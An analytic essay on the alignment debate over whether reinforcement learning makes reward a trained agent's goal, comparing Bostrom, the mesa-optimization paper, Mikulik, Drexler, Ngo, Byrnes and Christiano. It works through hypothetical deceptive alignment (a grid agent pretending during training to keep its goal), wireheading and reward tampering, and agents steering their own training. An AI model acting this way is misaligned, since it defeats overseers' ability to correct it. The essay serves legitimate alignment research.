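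According to Bostrom, RL works on weak agents because people control the reward channel and the surroundings. Turner has an answer to this, though he did not give it in these words. After training, a language model receives no reward for its answers, yet it usually stays helpful, so RL has done something more lasting than keep a reward-seeker in check. This doesn't settle what a far more capable system would do, but it fits Turner's picture of reward as a tool better than it fits Bostrom's picture of a constant goal.

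Turner also estimated that the field had lost tens of thousands of researcher-hours to deep mistakes of this kind. That included thousands of hours he had spent proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that RL produces reward maximizers. He guessed that Bostrom had simply repeated a phrase that RL researchers took from control theory.

Bostrom's book suggests that the idea reached him more directly. His formula for the reinforcement learner resembles AIXI, and the alternatives he considers are the ones Dewey had proposed. In the acknowledgements, he thanks both Hutter and Dewey for discussions, and Dewey also for especially detailed comments and research help. Bostrom's claim about the constant goal is nearly the one Dewey made about RL in 2011, so he probably adopted Dewey's argument and not just a phrase. That makes the mistake more serious, because Dewey's conclusion depended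 on that claim.

### Which algorithms did he mean?

The first defence in the comments came from tailcalled, who accused Turner of blurring the differences between algorithms. In older RL, the system acted on its own in the world and received reward as it went, whereas in RLHF people rate a network's outputs. Bostrom was writing about the older kind, so tailcalled did not think he was wrong to say something that fails for the newer kind. As evidence, tailcalled quoted the passage about evaluation functions and added that the standard algorithm people learned about then was temporal-difference learning, not REINFORCE.

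Another commenter pointed out that REINFORCE dates from 1992, 22 years before the book, and that many RL methods use some quantity to scale updates in the way Turner described. Tailcalled replied that in several of these methods the quantity is an estimate of an action's effect on all future reward. Researchers had invented such estimates to maximize reward more reliably, and tailcalled expected the estimates to keep improving. Tailcalled gave the example of DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined futures, and considered it a better match for what Bostrom discussed than anything done to chatbots.

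The evidence in Bostrom is mixed. He wrote that the learning "often" involves an evaluation function, so he did not limit himself to methods that use one, and he drew his conclusion about "any" reinforcement agent that understands the world well enough. He also discussed actor–critic systems, a family that includes PPO. But his premise that the agent receives reward as an input fits the older kind of RL, not a language model, which never sees its score unless a developer shows it. An agent that observes its reward at every step is much more likely to form a concept of it. Another reader thanked tailcalled for the reminder that RL used to involve reward during deployment.

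Even so, this defence is weaker than it seems. A temporal-difference learner acts on its estimates, and the two-row table above applies to it. DreamerV3 is a harder case for Turner, because if its model of the environment included the button, the system could reinforce a press it had only imagined. But the imagined reward is a prediction learned from past rewards, so before any real press it could be 10, 0 or anything in between. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, raised the related case of programs that search ahead, such as AlphaZero.

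### An agent that keeps learning

Kosoy defended Bostrom on other grounds. She took him to be describing a system that learns while it operates and pursues long-term consequences. This matches the text, in which experience continuously updates the evaluation function and the optimal learner adds up reward over the rest of its life. She thinks such systems are the right ones to worry about, because an AI that can defend the world against other dangerous AIs will need these properties. Chatbots trained with RLHF looked different, but she noted that developers had since moved on to RL over long chains of reasoning and would probably go further.

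Learning during operation weakens one of Turner's arguments. He relied on the robot never pressing the button in training, but a robot that never stops learning could press it by accident at any point in its working life. Still, Kosoy's two properties don't make reward the goal. People learn continuously and plan for the distant future, yet most of them want things other than their brain's reward signal.

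She anticipated that Turner might say deep learning will settle on some model that does not maximize reward. She agreed that this is often true but denied that it is a reason to relax. She argued that RL algorithms are designed with reward maximization in mind, and that if a system would be dangerous even when learning works perfectly, errors in learning are unlikely to make it safe. She compared Turner to someone who hopes that a rocket will reach the moon *because* the equations of its flight leave out some errors.

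Another participant replied that the errors might well help in one case. Hacking the reward counter might give the maximum reward, but the system might never discover the hack by chance, or might foresee it and avoid it on purpose, as people avoid addictive drugs they know to be pleasurable. The reward function would be wrong because it rewards hacking, but the system would also have failed to learn what the function rewards, so the two errors would cancel out. The commenter claimed only that such arguments are worth considering.

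Kosoy answered that nothing cancels out. A system that does not wirehead still has some other goal that nobody chose, and she expects that goal to be just as bad. She added that a learner biased towards simple goals is more likely to learn "make these particular bits of the input high" than to learn human preferences, because human preferences are much more complex.

I think Kosoy is right that avoiding one bad goal doesn't ensure a good one, so Turner needs a separate argument that training can aim at something worthwhile. But her defence keeps Bostrom's worry by giving up his claim that the agent's goal stays fixed at reward, since she grants that training often produces some other goal.

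### High scores and the highest score

Others had defended Bostrom, but the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan thought he had fallen into one of two confusions common in the field. The first is to mistake the objective used to train a policy for the rule the policy uses to choose actions. The second, which Chan thought was Bostrom's, is to assume that a policy *optimized for* reward is *optimal for* reward. An agent that wireheads does get more reward than an honest one, so the best possible policy must get at least as much reward as wireheading would. But training may not find a policy anywhere near the best possible one. Chan added that reasoning about the best possible policy is sometimes valuable, and that people go wrong when they treat it as the expected result of training.

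The disappearance of "optimal" from the box of formulas is good evidence for Chan's reading. The table entry fits it too, since Bostrom expects wireheading "when the system becomes more intelligent", which suggests he assumed that greater intelligence would bring a learner closer to the optimal policy. But he also wrote "seeks" and "final goal", which describe what the agent is trying to get. A policy could be optimal for reward without seeking it, if the only way to earn reward were to put trash away. So Bostrom seems to have made both of the mistakes Chan describes.

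One commenter in the thread doubted that the difference matters for strong systems. The commenter argued that an agent that has learned a general procedure for getting more reward will do better across varied tasks than one with fixed habits, so training a capable enough agent to increase reward produces one that tries to increase reward. This is the best argument for Bostrom's conclusion, and it resembles Cohen's argument about unfamiliar video games. It gives a reason why training would favour reward-seeking, which Bostrom did not. But it is a forecast that could turn out false, whereas Bostrom presented the constant goal as part of what a reinforcement learner is.

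### Grading the passages

Page numbers here are those of the 2014 hardback.

| Passage in *Superintelligence* | Definitional | Goal-specification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading as a failure mode (chapter 8) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Evolution and human values (pp. 187–191) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Evaluation functions and the constant goal (pp. 188–189) | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
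| Formula for the optimal learner (p. 194) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Remarks on reinforcement learners and actor–critic systems (p. 194) | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Summary table (p. 207) | Silent | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The definitional claim gets a milder grade in the summary table because of the word "typically". Someone can think that RL usually produces reward-seekers and accept that it need not. In the section on evaluation functions, Bostrom makes no such exceptions and says that the goal of reinforcement-learning agents in general, if they have one, is reward.

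The remarks on page 194 would not address any of the three claims if "a reinforcement learner" still meant the optimal one, but the sentences about weak agents and actor–critic systems count against that reading. Even if Bostrom was only asking what the ideal agent's incentives would look like in a less capable version, he then used the result to reject RL as a method, which requires the result to hold for agents that RL would produce.

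Turner's quotation from page 253 is therefore representative, and if anything he picked the more cautious wording. His critics in the thread argued that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind, that his worry still holds despite Turner's correction, or that he had mixed up two kinds of optimization, but none of them argued that Bostrom had already made Turner's point.

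## Did the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization already make the point?

In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Chris van Merwijk said he thought Turner's basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in the 2019 paper he had written with Evan Hubinger and others, which defined inner and outer alignment. Hubinger wrote that the paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function. By contrast, nobody in the thread about Bostrom claimed that he had made Turner's point.

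Van Merwijk has as much authority to speak for the paper as Hubinger, since Hubinger and colleagues note that the first four authors contributed equally. The paper appeared in June 2019, three years before Turner's essay, so it could have made the point first. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, supported the research. Whether van Merwijk is right depends on what the paper claims.

### Two searches and two objectives

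Gradient descent, the usual training method, searches for network parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of search the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. Sometimes the resulting network runs a search of its own, for example by comparing plans. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they chose as the opposite of "meta", and its search criterion the *mesa-objective*. They hoped these terms would replace "optimization daemon", Yudkowsky's term on Arbital, which they found misleading.

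*Risks from Learned Optimization* says that in reinforcement learning "the base objective is generally the expected return". The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good performance, and no programmer writes it. After training, the network's actions depend only on what is inside it, so the mesa-objective determines what it does in situations training did not cover.

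"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a *behavioral objective*, the goal an observer would infer from watching the system. Even a bottle cap has one, which is just to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective depends on a system's internals, so a robot that pressed its reward button out of habit could be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense without having a mesa-objective.

Many trained networks will not be mesa-optimizers. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to build a searcher for it. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as the environment becomes more varied, and they illustrate this with a small model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning habits, which it has to spread over N different situations. Or it can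 spend f(x) of it on a searcher that supplies x bits of optimization in every situation it meets. The total for each situation is:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability uses up 50 of it, so f(x) = 50x.

| Searching ability | Bits per situation, 10 situations | Bits per situation, 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 10 bits | 60 | 15 |
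| 20 bits | 20 | 20 |

Training does best by tuning habits when there are ten situations and by building a searcher when there are a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. But it at least gives a reason why training might produce a system with a goal, which Bostrom had taken for granted.

### Scoring well for the wrong reason

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as in training, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data. In the paper's main example, an agent learns to solve mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent whose objective is to reach red things gets the same reward as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the first agent would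 head for the red objects. Turner's example, in which the goal is the only red object in every training level, has the same structure.

Hubinger and colleagues then describe several ways in which a cleaning robot could do good work in training without wanting what its trainers reward.

| Kind of pseudo-alignment | What the robot wants | Why it cleans in training | What it does later |
|---|---|---|---|
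| Side-effect | To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | Scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
| Instrumental | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest place to find dust | Vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Suboptimality | As little stuff in existence as possible | It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Learns the truth and stops cleaning |

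"Risks from Learned Optimization" groups side-effect and instrumental alignment together as *proxy alignment*, because in both cases the robot pursues something that was correlated with clean floors in training. It also describes *approximate alignment*, in which the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and pursues something close to it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives several reasons to expect such failures. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that likes pressing the button and an agent that likes the light behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training selects agents by what they do, and both agents press the button.

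Proxies also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. Pursuing a proxy requires a model of how actions affect the proxy, and pursuing the base objective may also require a model of how the proxy affects that objective. Since gradient descent improves each part of a network given the other parts, it tends to build simpler arrangements first. So Hubinger and colleagues suggest that systems may begin by pursuing proxies and become robustly aligned later, if at all.

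Trainers could try to rule out each wrong objective with a situation in which it leads to a low score, but there are many candidates. If the base objective takes 20 bits to write down, about a million shorter bit strings could describe a rival, and if it takes 30 bits, about a billion could.

### Deceptive alignment

In the paper's most alarming case, *deceptive alignment*, a system has learned what its trainers want and does it only because they would otherwise change it.

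The paper's example takes place on a grid of three squares by three. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and its trainers reward it for reaching corner A, at the top left. The agent wants corner B, at the top right, and wants it reached in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes. Training can change the agent only after the first two, and any visit to B during those two leads training to replace the agent's objective with A. The agent knows all of this and reasons as follows:

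1. If it goes to B now, training will change it, and it will go to A in every later episode.
2. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training will leave its objective alone.
3. Nothing can change it after the second episode, so it can then go to B three times.

Going straight to B gets the agent there once in five episodes, and pretending gets it there three times, so it pretends.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, because an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait. The system must also know that it is being selected, and for what. It might learn this in training or infer it from its surroundings, as people worked out that evolution had produced them. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, since otherwise it would gain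 nothing by pretending.

Even a system that cannot detect the end of training may have a reason to randomize its choices. If the agent didn't know which episode it was in and chose B at random half the time, it would reach B 1.125 times on average, compared with once if it always chose B.

The deceptive agent in this example does not want reward, but it knows exactly what earns it and collects all of it during training. Turner's robot also protects its current goal from training, but it does so by turning down a reward.

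### Could training instil the base objective itself?

Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that, after enough training in sufficiently varied environments, a system will have to fully represent the base objective somewhere. The base objective could become the mesa-objective, which they call *internalization*. The system could also build a model of the base objective and come to have a goal that points to the model, which they call *corrigible alignment*. Or the system could have the model and keep its old goal, which is deception.

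They then compare the three. A deceptive system has to spend computation looking for chances to defect, which favours internalization. But a system that has internalized the base objective must carry a complete description of it, while the other two can look up details in their surroundings, so a preference for short descriptions favours them. Learning facts may also be quicker than acquiring a new goal, because gradient descent makes only a small correction after each mistake. On the whole, they see more paths to deception than to robust alignment, though they call the analysis speculative and attach no probabilities to it. They argue that most objectives that fit the training data are wrong, and that once a system understands the base objective, training puts little pressure on its goal to change. (Turner later disputed counting arguments of this kind with Hubinger.)

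It is less clear what an internally aligned system would do with a reward button. In the maze, the base objective is "1 if reached a door, 0 otherwise", which depends only on what happens in the maze. An agent that had internalized it would walk to the blue doors and gain nothing by tampering with the counter that records its reward. But if the base objective is whatever number the training code receives, an agent that had internalized it would tamper with the counter. The examples of the doors, the lamp and corner A all fit an objective about the world, but the term "expected return" fits either reading because return is a sum of rewards.

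If the base objective is read as being about the world, a cleaning robot that wanted its button pressed would be pseudo-aligned, because presses went along with clean floors in training. Such a robot would be an example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about and a counterexample to Turner's prediction. The paper's arguments for expecting proxies give Turner only limited support, since the reward signal is one of the available proxies.

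### Mikulik's companion essay

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's four equal authors, turned a 2019 talk on it into *Utility ≠ Reward*. He opens by saying that the distinction between an RL agent's reward and its "utility", the goal it pursues, is crucial for alignment "yet is rarely drawn". He was working in the field, so his remark is evidence of what people there thought three years before Turner's essay.

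Mikulik then makes the definitional claim plainly, writing that it is not in general true that an RL agent's policy optimizes for its reward. In his version of the maze, an agent moved to new mazes might find the blue doors, break down and twitch, or competently collect red objects. Comparing the first and last cases suggests to him that a goal depends only on the policy, since both policies came from training on doors. He adds that even if some objective were proven safe to optimize, someone would still have to install it in the agent.

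Mikulik also went beyond the paper in two ways. He expected reward and utility to diverge in practice by default. And besides the two-step plan of inner and outer alignment, he proposed *end-to-end alignment*, which would set up training to produce a friendly goal without first matching it to a friendly reward. He said he was drawn to treating everything other than the system's goal as "merely levers that influence the outcome". Yudkowsky left end-to-end alignment out of *AGI Ruin*, and Turner's approach depends on it. Mikulik did not know how it would work in practice, and he warned that his views were not necessarily those of his co-authors.

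In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner credits Mikulik with pointing out that reward optimizes a trained agent without necessarily becoming what the agent optimizes for. He says his own essay goes further by, among other things, making the goal-specification claim and predicting that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal, original or otherwise. The prediction is new, but the goal-specification claim adds less to Mikulik's essay than to the 2019 paper, because Mikulik already treats reward as a lever rather than a goal. After the discussion, Turner reread Mikulik's essay, said he was pleasantly surprised by its treatment and hedges, and became more confident that at least some people had understood these points.

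### The exchange below Turner's essay

Turner's replies refer to his two correspondents as Chris and Evan, which shows who wrote what. Van Merwijk made the claim about the paper's contents and asked Turner to say briefly what was different. He also said he was somewhat surprised that people who had read the paper still took certain wireheading scenarios seriously, and that the paper might therefore not have conveyed everything he had in mind.

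Turner answered that the improbability of wireheading was only half of his essay, and that the other half was the goal-specification claim. The 2019 paper consistently calls reward functions "objectives". When Turner skimmed it, he could not find that claim, even though he knew what to look for.

Van Merwijk replied by comparing two versions of a sentence. The first was "a reward function is an objective, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that already exist in the model". The second said that a reward function is *not* an objective and was otherwise the same. He could see no difference in what they say about how training works, so he thought Turner was objecting to a word. Turner compared calling a reward function an objective to calling a blue cake red. He also asked who else had reasoned about which computations get reinforced, since he remembered the paper's arguments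 as being mostly about what training selects for.

In a much later reply, van Merwijk argued that the paper's story of deception makes sense only if training reinforces whatever computations produced the behaviour. This is a good argument. In the grid example, training rewards an agent for going to A and preserves an agent that wants B. Somebody who believed that reward plants a desire for reward could not have written that example. Another passage also supports him, because it considers what an update does to the machinery already in place. Hubinger and colleagues note that an update made after a system is caught defecting need not improve its goal, and might only improve its planning until it stops making detectable mistakes. Such passages are rare in the paper, though, and Turner's description of the rest is fair.

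Turner granted that the authors had good implicit models of the point, but thought that he would not have written the paper that way if he had deeply absorbed it. Van Merwijk objected to "implicit", saying the idea had run through all their thinking. He suggested a general pattern in which one person explains an idea, and a second doesn't get it from the explanation, works it out alone, writes a clearer version and concludes that the first version lacked the idea. Then a third person does the same to the second. He suspected that Turner was the second person.

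Other readers' experience fits this. Olli Järviniemi, who had made the mistake Turner criticizes, read about the 2019 paper first and could repeat its vocabulary, but he understood the problem only when he read Turner's essay some months later. He thought it helped that Turner avoided the four terms built from "base" and "mesa". A reader who nominated Mikulik's essay for a prize review thought it explained the paper's most important point better than the paper had. So van Merwijk could be right that the paper contained the idea even if Turner is right that it failed to teach it.

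Hubinger told Turner that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction, but he agreed that many "used to be making this mistake". He did not say that the field had always known, and Mikulik had written in 2019 that people rarely drew the distinction. Hubinger and Mikulik both co-wrote the paper that people cite as proof of prior knowledge, and together they date the spread of that knowledge to 2019 or later.

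Turner replied that a senior researcher he had asked about a particular training scenario had made the mistake and acknowledged it. Another respected researcher had seemed to make the same mistake some time after he and Turner had discussed Turner's essay. Turner said he was explaining the point every week, so he considered it irrelevant who had written what in the past. He guessed that many theorists would answer correctly if pressed but then go on reasoning as if they had never heard the answer. He named Hubinger as one of the people he would most expect to understand the point already.

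Turner did not name the researchers, so nobody else can check these anecdotes. If the anecdotes are accurate, they count against Hubinger's "most" but not against van Merwijk, because readers in 2022 could misunderstand a point that the 2019 paper had already made. Turner also said he would change his mind about novelty if he saw several comments from before his essay, by people he had not influenced, that clearly explained how reward shapes computation. He could remember one, by Wei Dai, from a few years earlier.

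### Claim by claim

| Text | Definitional | Goal-specification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Stated | Contradicted | Silent |
| *Utility ≠ Reward* | Stated | Silent | Implied |

The definitional claim is in the paper's introduction. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a trained system pursues any goal at all is "non-trivial". They later say that a mesa-optimizer might optimize for something other than the specified reward function. If Turner's basic point is the definitional claim, van Merwijk is right that the paper contains it.

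The word "objective" matters for the goal-specification claim. If we replace "base objective" with "training criterion" throughout the paper, the examples of the maze, the misguided cleaning robots and the deceptive agent still make sense. Outer alignment, the match between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, is harder to make sense of after the change. A criterion for adjusting parameters can have good or bad effects, but it makes sense to ask how far it is from a goal only if the criterion itself states a goal.

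The paper's safety advice also depends on this reading. Hubinger and colleagues write that if nobody can reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, some solution to both alignment problems will be necessary. Mikulik's end-to-end alignment, an idea he had the same year, would not require solving both. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that designers might reduce pseudo-alignment by combining a hard-coded planner with a model trained to predict reward, though they warn that the model could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. To Turner, this would be deliberately trying to build the planner that presses the button. The disagreement is therefore about more than vocabulary, although van Merwijk is right that it doesn't affect how the paper describes training.

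Hubinger and colleagues make one exception, saying that if a trained system runs no search of its own, it may be safe to train it on an objective that doesn't perfectly match the programmers' intentions. For such systems, a reward function could be useful without correctly stating the goal.

Hubinger defended the word on other grounds, saying that designers often structure reward functions as objectives and that anyone with access to AIXI could use a reward function to build a reward maximizer directly. He thought designers did this often enough to justify the paper's focus. Turner answered that AIXI and other hard-coded planners were the only exceptions he knew of, and that they would not lead to AGI. AIXI is an odd example to use in defending the paper, since the paper is about goals that nobody programmed.

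On 2 December 2022, Turner published a longer criticism of the division itself, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He criticizes a three-step strategy in which designers capture what they want in a loss function to a very high degree, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. He calls the first step *robust grading* and considers it harder than the entire actual alignment problem, because the grading has to remain safe when a clever agent optimizes it directly. He also thinks the loss function does not have to reflect what people want, and that making an AI care about a grading procedure is unnecessary and very hard.

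The robot that tips out its bin and fills it again shows why the difference matters. Under the three-step strategy, the designers have to repair the reward before they can safely train a robot to maximize it. On Turner's view, the flawed reward may be good enough if training on it produces a robot that cares about tidy rooms, but the designers need to know in advance whether it will. Turner admitted in the 2022 discussion that he had "relatively little idea" how to improve a reward function in this sense, because he did not know how rewards map onto what an AI comes to care about. Hubinger responded that he had made exactly this point in an earlier essay on how people could become confident that a machine-learning system is safe. Turner said the approach in that essay sounded good to him.

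Another researcher accepted Turner's criticism of inner alignment but kept a two-step approach. This researcher argued that, even with a perfect reward function, an AI doesn't need to optimize for reward internally to behave well, and doing so wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. Designers could instead specify the reward and then look for a policy that performs adequately by that standard, whatever its internal goals. This answers Turner's objection to making the AI care about its grades, but not his objection to robust grading, because the reward still has to be a good measure of what people want.

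Mikulik is rated "silent" on the goal-specification claim, though it is a close call. His remark about levers comes very close to making that claim, but he also offers the two-step plan, in which the reward has to match human preferences, and he leaves the choice open.

The paper partly supports Turner's prediction but does not make it. Hubinger and colleagues expect that when training cannot distinguish between objectives, most mesa-optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. But they leave open the possibility that a system internalizes the base objective, and the reward signal itself is one of the proxies a system could adopt. Mikulik discusses the reward signal specifically and expects the agent's goal to differ from it by default, which implies Turner's prediction for any system that has a goal.

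Van Merwijk came closest to Turner's reasoning. He said in the discussion that he had been correcting people for some time, mostly off the forum, by telling them not to expect wireheading from RL agents in general unless the training environment offered that option. This is nearly Turner's argument about the button that the robot has never pressed. But he said so after Turner's essay appeared, and the conversations he described left no public record, so his comment cannot raise the grade of the 2019 paper.

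## What were other alignment researchers saying by mid-2022?

Van Merwijk's conversations left no public record, but Eric Drexler, Richard Ngo and Steve Byrnes had each made Turner's point in print before he did, distinguishing reward from a trained system's goals. In the summer of 2022, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano made the opposite forecast, that training tends to produce systems that seek reward, and described the mechanism that Bostrom had left out.

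### Drexler, Ngo and Byrnes

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services rather than as a single agent with goals of its own. Section 18 is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents".

In that section, Drexler separates the RL system from the agent it trains. For the cleaning robot, the RL system is the person with the button and the rule that turns presses into updates, and the agent is the robot's policy. He writes that rewards serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". He adds that the points designers give in reward shaping are distinct from the value of reaching the goal.

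Drexler therefore stated the definitional claim and the goal-specification claim more than three years before Turner. He made the prediction less clearly. He implied it for the systems of 2019 but left it open for later ones, since he was writing about "current practice" and allowed that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of self-modifying ones. He later judged in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model of AI development fits today's reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

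He also observed that developers keep varying their RL systems and selecting among them. The reader who quoted section 18 beneath Turner's essay thought this undermined the idea of one big training run whose reward has to be right the first time. If developers notice that the robot hides trash under the rug, they can change the reward and train again.

Turner replied that he should probably get around to reading the report, since "it made these points well before I did". He was working on this question and had not read the report, so a point's appearance in print is weak evidence that the field knew it.

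Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), a long introduction to the case for worrying about advanced AI, describes the choice of objective function as the most powerful tool developers have for aligning a system. Ngo explains that the objective function is powerful because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition", not because it defines those motivations. He concludes that people should worry less about the extreme optima of an objective function, which will never come up in training and would probably involve tampering. If a button in the cleaning robot's room gives a reward of 10, the policy that gets the most reward presses it all day. Following Ngo's advice, people would instead ask how thousands of rewarded acts of tidying change the robot.

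This passage is very close to Turner's advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. Turner agreed with it when Ngo quoted it to him, but thought it was too mild to correct "the enormous mistakes" he saw in other people's work. Ngo makes the definitional and goal-specification claims but not the prediction, since a robot could come to care about reward through ordinary samples without ever pressing the button.

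Turner had told van Merwijk that earlier explanations of his points would change his mind about their novelty. Drexler's and Ngo's passages are roughly such explanations. Both cover the goal-specification claim, which Turner could not find in the 2019 paper.

Byrnes studies AGI that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does, by a form of model-based RL. Turner credits him with briefly pointing out part of the mistake. In a series of posts on brain-like AGI from the first half of 2022, Byrnes argued that such a system does not judge its plans by the reward it expects. He later explained why, using AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by exploring possible continuations. AlphaZero rates most of the positions it imagines with a learned value function, and uses the actual result only when the game is about to end. An AGI would have to rely on a learned function even more often.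 No programmer could write a reward function that scores a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, but a learned function could rate it.

Byrnes thought that the learned ratings might or might not eventually match the reward, depending on the algorithm and the environment. An AGI would operate in a changing world with far too many possible actions to try, some of which can't be undone.

He drew a weaker conclusion than Turner. He said that if he had written Turner's essay, he would have limited it to a class of model-based algorithms and replaced "the agent won't try to maximize reward" with "the agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward". With "necessarily" added, the sentence makes the definitional claim but not the prediction. In a 2023 note correcting the essay, Turner instead limited it to model-free methods such as PPO.

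### Christiano's argument from imperfect scoring

Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, agreed in a comment under Turner's essay that trained policies are probably not purely optimizers of anything and that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy. But he usually expected training to favour reward-seeking over time. He argued that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task.

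The reason is that people make mistakes when they hand out rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot's job is to throw away trash and leave everything else alone, and a person scores each room 1 or 0. In 20 of 1,000 rooms, the scorer mistakes a paper sculpture for trash.

| What the robot tries to do | Rooms done properly | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task | 1,000 | 980 |
| Earn the reward | 980 | 1,000 |

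If the reward-seeking robot wrongly predicts the scorer in more than 20 rooms, it earns less than the robot that just does the job. This is why Christiano's argument starts from a system that already understands a lot.

Training can distinguish seeking reward from doing the job only in the rooms with a sculpture. Suppose the developers use GRPO with eight attempts per room, and the policy seeks reward in half of its attempts and does the job in the other half. In an ordinary room, all eight attempts earn 1, so the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In a room with a sculpture, the average reward is 0.5, so the reward-seeking attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5. Every update that distinguishes between the two behaviours therefore favours seeking reward.

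Turner had written that he knew of no good mechanistic story in which AIs get very smart and primarily optimize a reward signal. Christiano thought this was wrong, because if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the first. Turner replied that a lower loss may explain why something *should* happen, but he was asking for the chain of causes by which it does. He granted that the argument was "possibly a good one".

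Christiano also questioned Turner's claim that training only strengthens thoughts a system already has. If that were true, he argued, it would be hard to explain how GPT-3 came to process the meaning of words, since it must have begun with only statistical associations. Turner first answered with the example of an agent that earns reward for leaving a maze to the right. The agent has to tell exits from walls, so training will build some representation of the maze, but it has no comparable need to represent the number in the computer that triggers the updates. This explains why the agent needn't think about reward, but it doesn't show that training only strengthens what is already there. Turner later told Christiano that his own focus on existing computations had been "imprecise/wrong for reasons like this", and that he had updated the essay. The correction of November 2022 was therefore partly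 a result of Christiano's objection.

They also disagreed about how much evidence people provide about RL agents. Christiano considered the evidence weak, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward. People's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed did not look to him like products of RL on an inner reward signal. Cohen had a similar objection. Byrnes answered that the code for any model-based RL agent also contains much besides RL, such as a world model trained on prediction, and people still call the result an RL agent.

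### What happens to behaviour that nobody tries

Byrnes thought Christiano was neglecting incomplete exploration. If all eight attempts leave the sculpture alone, they all earn 0, so the advantages are zero again and the policy doesn't change. The robot misses out on 20 points of reward and has no way of learning that it could have earned them.

Complete exploration would not solve the problem, because an agent that tries everything would soon destroy itself, as Turner had also argued. Byrnes expects designers to want an agent that uses foresight and explores only when it has a reason to. Such an agent can decline to try cocaine because it foresees becoming addicted, and it might never wirehead for the same reason.

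Christiano was not persuaded. He answered that incomplete exploration could lead a system to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". He thought a system would encounter mismatches in ordinary work, without exploring anything unusual.

The strength of this answer depends on how easy the rewarded mistake is to make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of throwing out the sculpture, there is an 80% chance that it happens at least once in 160 attempts across 20 rooms, and training can then reinforce it. If the rewarded act is pressing a hidden button, with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, the chance over 160 attempts is about 1 in 6,000. So Christiano is right about everyday scoring errors, but Byrnes has the stronger argument when the only way to get extra reward is to seize control of it.

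Another participant made the same distinction in the thread. This person found Byrnes's account plausible if reward and the task diverged only when the AI took over the reward channel entirely. They found it less plausible if there are always small deviations, as in RLHF, where a model can "almost always do slightly better" by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Byrnes agreed, "other things equal", but said that regularization might make other things unequal. Regularization means extra pressures in training, for example towards small parameters, which can favour one policy over another that earns slightly more reward.

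Even if the robot throws out a sculpture and earns a point for it, training may only strengthen a habit of throwing out paper objects. A robot with that habit earns the full 1,000 points without thinking about the scorer. The argument for reward-seeking is stronger when the scoring errors vary. If one scorer mistakes sculptures for trash, another overlooks dust behind doors and a third likes the cushions straight, a policy that relies on habits needs a separate one for each scorer, but a policy that works out what the scorer will like can handle all three the same way. Turner had conceded in his essay that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since it would be useful in all of them. He added that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded things.

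### Raspberries and blueberries

Byrnes and Turner also believed that an intelligent agent could steer its own training. Byrnes imagined a system whose first few rewards correlate almost perfectly with completing the task. It might come to want task completion, reward or some of both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. But if it mostly wants to complete the task, and by then understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases in which reward doesn't match task completion, because they would change what it wants.

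Turner's version has an agent that has always earned 1 for raspberries. At the end of a new maze there is a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that if it gets the blueberry, training will make it a blueberry-seeker and it will collect fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. Under the REINFORCE rule from the worked example, if p is the chance of choosing the blueberry over a raspberry, the average push towards the blueberry is:

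learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (100 − 1)

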